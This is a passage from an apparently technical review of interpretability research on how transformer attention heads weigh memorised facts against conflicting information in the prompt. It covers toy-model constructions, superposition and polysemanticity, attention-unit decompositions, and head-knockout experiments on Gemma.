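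Li and colleagues say that the coefficients should vary between examples in practice. They connect this with Yu and colleagues' finding about training frequency, since a stronger $C_4$ entry for a common country would favour its memorised capital. But this doesn't explain why models are less likely to copy common cities than rare ones. More training on copying a city would, if anything, strengthen its $C_3$ entry and make copying more likely.

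The rule fits coherent conflicts less well. If we apply it to the France prompts with "is" as the query token and give every matching position the same score, "Beijing" follows an earlier "is" once in each prompt, while "France" appears twice in the substitution prompt and five times in the paragraph. With $C_1$ = 4 and $C_2$ = 2, "Beijing" would get 3.7 times as much of this attention as "France" in the substitution prompt but only 1.5 times as much in the paragraph. The paragraph should therefore favour the memorised answer more than the substitution prompt does, but in Gemma it favoured it less. The theoretical model shows how a conflict can arise inside one head, but it doesn't explain why a fluent paragraph is so much more effective than one sentence at overriding memory.

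It also simplifies the conflict, because the token competing with the memorised answer is a filler, whereas "Beijing" is the memorised answer to another question. As written, the OV circuit has no entries for copying answer tokens. Adding them would be easy, but the training argument covers only fillers.

### How training could produce the head

Writing down suitable weights doesn't show that training would find them. Li and colleagues argue that gradient descent could do so in two steps, under several simplifying assumptions:

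- Layer one already makes perfect marks, and the positional vectors play no further part.
- Attention in layer two is linear, which means that it uses the raw scores without a softmax.
- All the token vectors, marks and output directions are exactly orthogonal.
- No example occurs twice, and each filler is the correct answer to exactly one induction example.

Layer two starts with all its weights at zero and trains on both tasks together, using the standard loss for predicting the next token. For one prompt, the OV circuit moves in the direction

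$$-\nabla_{W_{OV}}\mathcal{L} = \Big(\sum_{k}\beta_k\,\mu(k)\Big)\Big(\sum_{j} a_j\,x_j\Big)^{\top}$$

where $a_j$ is the attention on position *j*, $x_j$ its vector and $\beta_k$ the target probability of token *k* minus the model's current prediction. At the start $\beta$ is close to 1 for the correct token and slightly negative for all others.

Attention is even across the prompt in the first training step, so the step links the correct answer to everything in that prompt. "France" always appears with "Paris" in a recall example, whereas any particular filler does so only by chance. Averaged over possible prompts, "France" is therefore linked more strongly to "Paris" than any filler is. For the same reason, the induction examples link each filler to itself, which copying requires. The OV circuit now has both its recall part and its induction part. The QK circuit has not changed, because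 its gradient depends on the OV circuit, which was still zero at the start of the step.

In the second step, the OV circuit shows where attention would be useful. The QK circuit moves in the direction

$$-\nabla_{W_{QK}}\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \gamma_i\,x_i\,x_T^{\top}, \qquad \gamma_i = \sum_k \beta_k\,\mu(k)^\top W_{OV}\,x_i$$

so the score for a position rises in proportion to how much attending there would help the correct answer. In induction prompts, the position with the largest $\gamma$ on average is the one that holds *b* and the mark for *q*. In recall prompts, attention concentrates on the subject. The head also learns to attend to the token after the subject, which carries a mark for it, but Li and colleagues regard this as harmless.

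Bietti and colleagues found the same order of learning when they trained their own two-layer model on induction. The second head's output matrix could learn its associations while attention was still nearly even, and the attention scores learned nothing useful until it had. Bietti and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that three gradient steps can build the whole induction mechanism, including the layer-one head that Li and colleagues take as given.

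Li and colleagues' proof has a gap at the start. It assumes linear attention with all parameters at zero, but it uses attention weights of 1/*T*, which is what softmax would give. With linear attention, the attention weights would be zero, so the output would be zero, both gradients would vanish and training would never begin. It should be possible to repair the argument by using softmax throughout, because softmax would rank the positions in the same order in the second step.

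The reliance on averages is another weakness. If each fact appears only once, the fillers that share a prompt with "France" gain almost the same link to "Paris" as "France" does. The subject stands out only when we average over all the fillers that could have appeared in the prompt. Several prompts for each fact would solve this, but the assumptions allow only one.

### One head has to do everything

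Even a flawless proof would leave open whether real models share heads. In this model, layer one is used for making marks, layer two has only one head, and there is no MLP to store facts, so if the model is to recall and copy, that one head must do both. The construction proves that one shared head is enough, but it doesn't prove that a model with many heads would learn to share them.

We can see this by splitting the head in two. One new head takes the $C_1$ and $C_3$ entries and only copies. The other takes the $C_2$ and $C_4$ entries and only recalls. Each now has its own softmax, so the logits in a conflict become $C_3e^{C_1}/(e^{C_1}+T-1)$ for the prompt's answer and $C_4e^{C_2}/(e^{C_2}+T-1)$ for the memorised one. With *T* = 20, $C_1$ = 4 and $C_3$ = $C_4$ = 10, the two designs compare as follows:

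| Design | Logit of the prompt's answer | Logit of the memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| One shared head, $C_2$ = 2 | 6.83 | 0.92 |
| Two separate heads, $C_2$ = 2 | 7.42 | 2.80 |
| One shared head, $C_2$ = 4.5 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Two separate heads, $C_2$ = 4.5 | 7.42 | 8.26 |

The separate heads also solve both tasks, and they give the same answer as shared heads whenever memory and context conflict. So a model's heads aren't necessarily shared just because its answers depend on the relative strength of memory and context.

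An experiment could detect one difference between the designs. In the shared head, raising $C_2$ takes attention away from the prompt's answer and halves its logit, while with separate heads, stronger recall leaves that logit at 7.42. If the same heads carry both answers, making a fact easier to recall should reduce how much those heads copy, even before later layers compare the two answers.

### Polysemanticity and feature superposition

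The word "superposition" suggests that a model might share heads because it is short of space, even when it has many heads. Feature superposition usually means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions. The features interfere slightly, but this does little harm if few are active at once.

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on interpretability terms, distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron or head responds to several unrelated things, and feature superposition is one possible explanation for it. The essay gives the example of a small network that can multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*, by approximating the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* and subtracting one from the other. Its neurons respond to both *x* and *y* and so look polysemantic, although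 the problem has only two dimensions and the network has room to represent both separately. A suitable rotation of the axes recovers the separate features in such cases, but no rotation can do so in feature superposition, because there are more features than axes.

By this test, Li and colleagues' head is polysemantic but doesn't involve feature superposition. In the training argument, every token vector, mark and output direction is exactly orthogonal to the others. This requires about three dimensions per token, or roughly 3,000 for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. Subjects and fillers occupy separate parts of this space, and the OV circuit splits exactly into one matrix that recalls and another that copies. The head adds the two matrices' outputs, but either signal can be recovered without any trace of the other.

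Bietti and colleagues' hand-written construction uses random vectors, which are only nearly orthogonal, with a typical overlap of about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. But they treat this overlap as negligible noise and don't use it to explain why the head has two roles. They also use "superposition" in a weaker sense, for any sum of vectors, such as a token's vector plus its position vector. CP superposition in the toy model is closest to this sense.

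The distinction affects whether researchers can remove one role from a shared head and keep the other. If the two roles lie in orthogonal directions, someone who finds those directions can do this, even though knocking out the whole head would remove both. If a head packs many facts and copying rules into too few dimensions, the roles can't be separated perfectly. Real heads probably do this to some degree, because their OV circuits work through a narrow space while the model stores many facts. The essay's author suspects that superposition causes a substantial share of the observed polysemanticity, but has no demonstration of the alternative in a real model either.

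### Models that can choose

A model can also have too few heads to handle each task separately. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) examines small attention models that learn several regression tasks from examples in the prompt. With two tasks and four heads, the model uses a separate pair of heads for each task. With only three heads, the two tasks share a head, which the paper also calls superposition. The shared head contributes negatively to one task and positively to the other, while the remaining two heads each contribute mainly to a different task.

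Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for models that learn several regression tasks together. At first the loss falls slowly while the heads become slightly specialised in individual tasks. Each head then specialises fully in one task, and the loss drops quickly. The final model performs within a constant factor of the best possible multi-head attention model. Training can therefore produce specialised heads without anyone designing them to specialise.

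The answers in both results come from examples in the prompt, so neither result is about memory. But they do show that Li and colleagues' conclusion depends on the number of heads. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, which is plenty for two tasks, but a language model learns far more than two, so some heads will probably have to serve more than one task. It doesn't follow that factual recall and copying share heads, or that the shared heads are the most influential.

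A model with MLPs can also store memorised knowledge outside its attention heads. Bietti and colleagues trained on sequences of characters in which most characters followed the general statistics of Shakespeare's text, while a few "trigger" characters were always followed by a character specific to that sequence. Their simplified model had one head in each of two layers, as in Li and colleagues' design, plus a feed-forward layer at the end. The feed-forward layer learned the general statistics first, and the attention heads then learned to copy. Adding this one layer was therefore enough to let the model learn the two kinds of knowledge in different places.

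The separation wasn't perfect. Later in training, the feed-forward layer drifted away from the plain statistics, probably because it had begun to use the copying head's output to help select between the two sources. When the trigger characters were the same in every sequence, the copying head of a standard two-layer transformer acted only on those characters. The character it copied came from the prompt, but its QK circuit had memorised when to copy, so even a fairly pure context head can contain some parametric knowledge.

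Still, these general statistics are an easier kind of memory than a fact about France, because they depend only on the current character, which a feed-forward layer can read directly. In Li and colleagues' recall task, the subject is at another position, so attention must at least fetch it, though an MLP could then look up the answer. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, analyse a similar split between attention and the MLP. Their prompts list pairs of subjects and answers that share an unstated relation, then give a new subject. The model must infer the relation from the prompt and recall the matching answer from its weights. They prove that fine-tuning gives a one-layer transformer a specific pattern of attention between pairs of tokens, and in their experiments the pattern also appears when the MLP has learned its facts through pretraining.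 Here the answer depends on both context and memory, but the attention head doesn't have to store that answer.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) likewise assigns contextual knowledge to an induction head and pretrained knowledge to a feed-forward network. It points out that in the simplest version, where the network stores the logarithm of each token's probability, a token that never followed the current one in training gets a score of minus infinity. No prompt could then make the model produce that token, which isn't how real induction heads behave. So even in a model with separate components, the two sources of knowledge need to have comparable strengths.

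### A test with eight heads per layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this view directly in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a two-layer transformer with eight heads in each layer and no MLPs. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character for the model to label. One of the two labelled characters always belonged to the same class as the third, so the model could copy that character's label. Each of the 12,800 classes also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels instead.

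Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to see which source the model relied on. The swap creates a small knowledge conflict, because each character's label in the prompt then contradicts the one from training. The model followed the prompt early in training, but later it followed the memorised labels, almost always by the end. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could both use labels from the prompt and recall memorised ones.

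The layer-two heads hardly changed during this reversal. When Singh and colleagues put the final layer-two weights into earlier versions of the model, all but the very earliest versions behaved much as before. The change came from the layer-one heads, which first attended to the preceding token, as in ordinary induction, and later to the current token. The same layer-two heads therefore used context or memory depending on the input they received from layer one. This is close to the switching reading, though the switch happened during training rather than between prompts.

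Sharing also helped the model learn. When Singh and colleagues randomised the labels from prompt to prompt, so that only copying from the example could work, a new model learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it layer-two weights from a model that had ended up relying on memorised labels. This suggests that training might favour shared heads even without a shortage, because a head built for one purpose makes the other easier to learn. But when a model was trained only on prompts that required memorised labels, its layer-two weights could support copying from examples only if they were taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. After that they had apparently become too specialised.

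Singh and colleagues summarise these dynamics with a small mathematical model, in which training adjusts four vectors to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Here products such as *abc* are tensor products, and the stars mark the target values. The first bracket measures how well the model follows the prompt, and the next factor measures how well it uses memorised labels. Both need *b* and *c*, which represent the shared heads in layer two, while *a* and *d* compete for layer one through the last term. Copying from the example dominates at first because *a* is smaller and quicker to learn, but the constant μ gives memorised labels the advantage in the long run. Simulations reproduce the rise and fall seen in the transformer, though the sharing is an assumption of this model and not a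 result.

This partly supports Li and colleagues, since it shows that recall and copying can share heads when eight are available. But the final model could use a memorised label only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When it didn't, accuracy was 0.08%, against 0.008% for guessing. The layer-two heads always copied a label from the prompt, and memory only determined which label they attended to. Recalling "Paris" from a prompt that never mentions Paris requires the $C_4$ entries in Li and colleagues' OV circuit, and this model had almost no equivalent. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs and reduced the number of classes and examples, the model became much better at pure recall, which again suggests that MLPs are a natural place for memory.

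Each of the eight heads worked in only eight dimensions, while the model had 12,800 labels to learn. Singh and colleagues suspect that several heads jointly stored each association, though they call the evidence preliminary. On average the eight heads attended to the same places, but they often differed on individual prompts. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when the other seven were switched off, but often made the model worse when all eight were active.

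## The view that a whole head is the wrong unit

Singh and colleagues suspect that several heads jointly store each association, which would be a problem for both accounts so far. If eight heads each hold part of one association, it makes little sense to ask whether any one of them is a memory head, a context head or both. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that this sharing across heads, called attention superposition, may be common. An "attention unit" is their term for a piece of attention that carries one kind of information between certain pairs of tokens and is small enough to understand by itself.

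### More rules than heads

A skip-trigram is a rule that predicts the next token from the current token and one earlier token, whatever lies between them. If "keep" appeared earlier, "in" suggests "mind", "at" suggests "bay" and "an" suggests "eye". These rules are hard for one head because they all have the same earlier token. Anthropic trained a toy model on skip-trigrams to produce attention superposition.

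Suppose that a one-layer model has to score a next token *k* when the current token is *d* and "keep" came earlier. If no other token contributes anything, the logit is

$$\text{logit}(k \mid d) = \sum_h A_h(d)\,w_h(k)$$

where $A_h(d)$ is head *h*'s attention weight from *d* to "keep", and $w_h(k)$ is the score that the head's OV circuit gives to *k* when its input is "keep". The current token affects only the attention weight. With one head, changing "in" to "at" therefore multiplies every score by the same positive number. A head that ranks "mind" above "bay" after "in" must rank them the same way after "at".

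Two heads can manage all three rules. Let the first add 4 points to "mind" and 3 to "eye", and the second add 4 to "bay" and 3 to "eye":

| Current token | Attention to "keep" in head 1 and head 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "eye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| at | 0 and 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| an | 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

"Eye" has the highest total score only because the two heads' scores are added together. Labelling each head by its top token, as the extraction rate does, would identify a "mind" head and a "bay" head but no "eye" head.

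Two heads can hold more than three rules. We can draw each answer as an arrow in a plane, with its scores from the two heads as coordinates. The two attention weights form another arrow, and an answer's logit is the dot product of its arrow with the attention arrow. If five answer arrows of equal length are spread over a quarter circle, 22.5 degrees apart, each answer has the highest logit when the attention arrow points in its direction. With answer arrows of length 10 and an attention arrow of length 1, the right answer has a logit of 10 and its closest competitor 9.2. This resembles feature superposition, with heads in place of dimensions. The geometry is only an illustration, but He and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers constructed a case with five units in two heads.

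### Superposition or division of labour

Greenspan and Wynroe's *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a simpler Anthropic model with two heads. Its tokens are numbers, and all the skip-trigrams begin with the token 0. The first head attends from the current token to itself, so its OV circuit does receive the token that distinguishes the rules. The head promotes the answer that would be right if a 0 had appeared earlier. If the source token is something other than 0, the second head cancels the first head's output by adding its negative.

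Suppose that "0 … 3" should lead to 7. The first head raises the score for 7 by 5 points whenever the current token is 3. The second head can attend to 0 if the prompt contains one, and otherwise to the current token. Its OV circuit adds nothing when the head attends to 0, and lowers the score for 7 by 5 points when it attends to 3. With 3 as the current token, the two heads together add 5 points to the score for 7 if the prompt contains a 0, and nothing if it doesn't.

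Anthropic's researchers doubted that this should be called superposition. Each head has a job that we can state in a sentence, and the pair combines two simple operations into a more complex one, as network layers routinely do. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They reserve the term for layers that perform more computations than there are heads involved, and note that this might not generally be the case when a computation spans several heads.

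That criterion is hard to apply because it depends on what we count as one computation. The many skip-trigrams in the two heads of the model that cancels suggest superposition, but two rules describe everything that model does. The three-rule example has no such summary, so the case for superposition is better there. In both cases, we can't tell what the pair of heads does from either head's output alone, which matters more for knowledge conflicts than whether we call it superposition.

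Greenspan and Wynroe built a two-head model to show that heads may share work even when the current token never changes. Each relevant prompt ends in 0 and contains exactly two tokens from 1 to 4, and the right answer depends on the pair. After training, each head attended only to whichever of the two tokens ranked higher in that head's fixed order. One head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was 1, 4, 3, 2.

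In a prompt with 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which it would not do if there were a 2, so it promotes the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it promotes the answers for 4 with 2, 4 with 3 and 4 with 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote. A head's output can thus depend on tokens that it doesn't attend to, and splitting that output by source position, as Chughtai and colleagues did, would not show this. But a single head with at least four dimensions could also solve the task, so the task doesn't require heads to share the work.

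### One head with several roles

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic, meaning that they perform several unrelated tasks. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "this token is a surname". For each head, the researchers looked at the ten features most closely tied to it and judged by eye whether they had a common theme.

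The figure is rough. He and colleagues describe related work by Krzyzanowski and others as leaving more than 90% of GPT-2's heads uninterpreted, which is a weaker claim than saying they are polysemantic. A head whose features seem unrelated may have several roles, or one role that nobody has thought of.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) show in *HeadVis* how much work it takes to decide between these for a single head. HeadVis is an Anthropic tool for viewing what a head does across ordinary text. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to measure the width of a line by attending from one newline to a previous one. The tool revealed that the head also attends between the two tokens of a year, from "776" to "1" in 1776, and between the pieces of long words, from "ability" to "interpret".

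The researchers then took the token pairs where the head's output was largest and collected its queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. In each of the three sets, the behaviours fell into separate clusters along the few directions of greatest variation. Most other examples fitted one of the three behaviours, so the researchers are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic. They add that a better test would be to split the head into one head per behaviour and check that together these reproduce the original. Unexpectedly, in the behaviour with years, the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

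Another head in the same model shows that the number of roles a head has can depend on how it is described. Earlier work had found that this head selects answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text it also handled sentiment labels and dialogue between two speakers, with different features active in each case. But its OV circuit always copied what it attended to, and its key weights mapped several nearly orthogonal features close together, all of which marked some content as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general role, which is to pick out content that the model is about to repeat. Such a head would look like a context head in a knowledge conflict but like a different kind of head in a multiple-choice test.

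Several roles can also exist inside the QK circuit of one head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's attention score by pairs of features. If the vector at the current position is a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the vector at an earlier position is a sum of features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$, the score before the softmax is

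$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term gives the amount that one pair of features adds to the score, so the researchers can list the pairs in order of size.

They tried this on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a feature for "Mary" at the end of the prompt matched a feature for "token after Mary" at "Sue", as in ordinary induction. Independently, features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other at the same two positions. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. The heads therefore attended to "Sue" for both reasons, and many other feature pairs also contributed. The method's explanation is incomplete because the softmax makes positions compete, and a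 score at one position doesn't explain why a head ignored the others.

*Beyond Components* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It splits heads and MLPs into orthogonal directions and reports independent computations within a single head. It tests the method on standard tasks, including the two-name task that Wang and colleagues studied.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides some evidence against this view. It compares the sets of components that matter for different tasks. The vast majority of the components that two tasks share are MLP blocks, while heads appear mainly among the components specific to one task. Heads are therefore more specialised than MLP blocks, at least on these tasks. They could still be polysemantic if their other roles lie outside the tasks compared, but the result suggests that sorting heads by task isn't hopeless.

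### One role in several heads

He et al. looked for attention units by training a replacement for each attention layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. The replacement receives the same input as the original layer and learns to predict its output. It has far more heads than the original, but each can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream, and only the most active heads at each position are used. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads in a layer with about 6,000, of which 64 could be active for any token. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced 32 heads with about 32,000, of which 128 could be active.

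One of the learned heads for Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". When "thank" or "with" recurs after an earlier "thank you" or "with you", this head raises the score of "you". In the original model, this function is split almost equally between two induction heads in layer 5. About 25% of the learned heads were spread across several original heads in this way.

Llama 3.1 8B used several units to fetch even a single number. For the prompt "36+62=", three learned heads moved information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Three more heads did the same for the second number.

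Lorsa's learned heads were about as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 automated comparisons across Pythia-160M's layers, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

The 25% figure gives only limited support to attention superposition, since it implies that about three-quarters of the units lie mainly in one head. He and colleagues ask why some units, such as induction, mostly lie within single heads while others don't. Part of the result also follows from Lorsa's design. An original head in Pythia-160M can copy any word through 64 dimensions, but each Lorsa head has only one, so Lorsa must divide a general copying head into many specific ones. Finding an induction head for "you" and another for surnames therefore doesn't show that these are separate operations in the model.

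The learned heads aren't fully independent. They share query and key weights in groups of 64 or 128, because smaller QK circuits performed much worse. Most of the heads never became active, and the method can't find units that span several layers.

For a more direct comparison, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained two replacements for an attention layer of an 18-layer model in *Progress on Attention*. In the first, which had 100,000 features, each feature could move information with any weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. In the second, each feature had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

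They describe this as a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition and ask readers to treat their results as preliminary. A model with more freedom should fit at least as well as one with less, so only the size of the gap counts as evidence. Here the gap is a factor of two to four, which is considerable.

The same work suggests that even a layer may be too small a unit. A single autoencoder for layers 4 and 10, which both have clear induction heads, needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by the heads each feature used, they found groups of every size and no natural division between narrow units and broad ones. There may therefore be no single right size for a unit to replace the head.

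Bushnaq and colleagues break down the weights instead of the outputs. They wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents. They trained the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few on any input and still works when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. In the layer they examined most closely, no query or key subcomponent lay entirely in one head.

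The researchers say this is weak evidence by itself, because a subcomponent can have weights in a head without doing anything useful there. Better evidence came from removing subcomponents in this layer, where one head is a typical previous-token head that puts about 60% of its attention on the token before. Removing one query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended there strongly, while removing any other had no visible effect. The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention to the last boundary in the text. So a single subcomponent acts in several heads and contributes to two behaviours.

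The heads involved mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that spreading the behaviour across heads may let the layer carry more information from the previous token than one head could. If so, a model might distribute a function for this reason even when it has no shortage of heads.

### A case with known computations

Nobody knows exactly which computations a language model performs, so a head that looks uninterpretable may be polysemantic, part of a larger circuit, or the wrong unit of analysis. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using artificial sequences, each generated jointly by several independent hidden processes, or factors. To predict the next token well, a transformer must track every factor and update its estimate of each one separately. The correct updates follow from the mathematics,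 so the researchers know what the attention layers have to compute.

The trained transformers represent the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports the same arrangement for a chain of five processes, even when each process depended on those above it. The subspaces overlapped at first and became orthogonal during training.

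We might expect separate representations to come with separate heads, but they need not. The correct update for a factor fixes only the total that all heads together add to that factor's subspace. In simplified form, if $A_h$ is head *h*'s attention to some earlier position and $c_{h,f}$ is the strength with which its OV circuit passes on information about factor *f*, the task fixes only

$$E_f = \sum_h A_h\,c_{h,f}$$

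for each factor. Suppose that the task requires 0.6 for one factor and 0.2 for another. Two specialised heads could attend with weights 0.6 and 0.2 and each pass on one factor at full strength. Two shared heads could do equally well with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Both pass on the first factor at half strength, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. For the second factor, the first head has strength 0.5 and the second −0.5, which gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

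In the shared design, neither head's attention weight matches anything in the task. Knocking out the second head lowers the first factor's total to 0.4 and raises the second factor's total to 0.4, so the head appears to support the first factor and oppose the second. Yet both totals are exactly right when both heads are present.

In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to handle one factor, and some contributed to several. How the heads divided the factors depended on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training. The paper therefore proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines attention patterns with OV circuits to recover each factor's total across heads, even when the individual patterns look meaningless.

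This result undermines an inference that both of the other accounts might invite, that memorised and contextual answers in orthogonal directions must come from separate heads. A shared head also need not entangle the two, as Li and colleagues' hand-built head already showed. But the model infers all the factors here from the sequence, and none corresponds to a stored fact that competes with the prompt.

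### Predictions for knowledge conflicts

Most of this research did not study knowledge conflicts. The nearest case is an experiment in which Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". The model got both right. Some heads attended from the stated colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. The heads' outputs marked the statement as plausible or discordant. The researchers had expected the model to recall the true colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

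In the yellow version, strengthening a feature for "red" and weakening one for "yellow" in the input to these heads' queries changed the reply from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single such head could also flip the reply. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

These heads don't fit any of the labels from earlier sections. The colour comes from the prompt, the link between bananas and yellow is stored in the model's weights, and one term in the QK circuit combines the two. The heads promote neither colour. Their output could still influence whether the model relies on the prompt, but the experiment only required the model to judge the statement, not to choose between "yellow" and "red" as an answer.

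A head from *HeadVis* also uses memorised geography to direct attention within the prompt. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. The vectors for a country and its cities were somewhat similar in the residual stream, with an average cosine of 0.17, but the head's query and key weights changed this to −0.47. Although none of these studies tested it, such a head could attend from the second "France" to "Beijing" in the substitution prompt about France because Beijing isn't French. If its OV circuit copied the attended token, the head would use stored knowledge to promote the prompt's answer.

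If the whole head is the wrong unit, interventions on smaller pieces should work better than PH3. Removing only the directions or feature pairs that copy "Beijing" should weaken the prompt's answer without affecting recall or the head's unrelated roles, while pruning the whole head should damage all three. Yu and colleagues saw similar damage on CounterFact, where scaling their two heads produced more invalid answers. But this could also happen if each head had one narrow role and was used outside its domain, so the result doesn't establish that the whole head is the wrong unit.

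A second prediction is that no single head should hold all of a source's influence, because the units that carry it spread across heads. The evidence is mixed. Reversing one head in Pythia-1.4b was enough to turn most answers towards the prompt, and two heads in GPT-2 small provided most of the heads' support for the true answer. Both findings suggest that at least some of the functions are concentrated in a few heads. But Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of Haiku's heads to change what it copied in a simple case of induction. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest, so part of the apparent spread came from self-repair.

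## Whether a head switches role or carries both answers at once

Even if a source's influence is spread over many heads, each head's share of it may change from prompt to prompt. The main evidence that it does comes from Li and colleagues, who knocked out parts of Gemma and compared the results on clean prompts, substitution conflicts and coherent conflicts.

### Removing parts of each layer

Li and colleagues restricted their capitals dataset to countries whose capital Gemma named correctly on the clean prompt. In each layer, they knocked out the attention block, the MLP, or both, and measured the average change in the probability of the memorised capital's first token.

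Removing almost any component made the memorised answer less likely on clean prompts and more likely in coherent conflicts. In substitution conflicts, some removals raised its probability and others lowered it. Only 6 of the 26 attention blocks, 1 of the 26 MLPs and no whole layer raised the memorised answer's probability on all three kinds of prompt when removed. Li and colleagues conclude that the same component can influence the two answers differently depending on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

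The paper cites the first Gemma release, whose 2B model has 18 layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26, so this is probably the model they used. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which model it was, because "layer 9, head 3" refers to different weights in each.

The low number of consistent components is weaker evidence than it seems. A context head that only copies the prompt's answer would have nothing to copy from a clean prompt, so removing it should barely affect the memorised answer, and even a tiny fall would exclude it from the count. A component is counted only if it suppresses facts that the model already recalls correctly when the prompt contains no false statement. Few components would do this even if every head had a fixed role. Comparing substitution conflicts with coherent ones is more informative, since both contain an answer to copy.

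An attention block also contains several heads. If one is a memory head and another a context head, the block's net effect can reverse when a paragraph makes the context head more active, even though neither head changes its role. We therefore need to measure heads individually to tell whether one switches role.

### Four heads

Li and colleagues ranked Gemma's heads by how much knocking out each one raised the probability of the prompt's answer in substitution conflicts. They then knocked out the top four in coherent conflicts. These are the average changes in probability:

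| Head (layer, number) | Prompt's answer: substitution | Prompt's answer: coherent | Memorised answer: substitution | Memorised answer: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| (15, 6) | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| (9, 3) | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| (13, 5) | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Removing head (9, 3) or head (13, 5) helps the prompt's answer after a single false sentence but hurts it after a coherent paragraph. The effects of removing head (8, 0) or head (15, 6) have the same direction in both contexts.

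The paper calls all four "context heads" because removing them in substitution conflicts shifts the model towards the context's answer. Jin and colleagues use the term in the opposite sense, for heads that promote the context's answer. By their definition, all four act as memory heads in substitution conflicts, and (9, 3) and (13, 5) become context heads in coherent conflicts.

The gains and losses in the table don't balance because other tokens also have some probability. In substitution conflicts, removing head (8, 0) added 0.18 to the probability of the prompt's answer but took only 0.03 from the memorised one. The remaining 0.15 came from other tokens, so this head may mostly support some other continuation and have little to do with the conflict. Head (9, 3) is a better example of a head that affects the competition between the two answers. Removing it lowered the probability of the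 memorised answer by 0.08 and raised that of the prompt's answer by 0.13.

### Whether general damage could explain the pattern

The memorised answer starts with a high probability on clean prompts, because the dataset contains only facts that Gemma knows, so it has little room to rise. In coherent conflicts its average probability is only about 0.03, which leaves little room to fall. General damage to the model could therefore produce much the same results as components that change roles.

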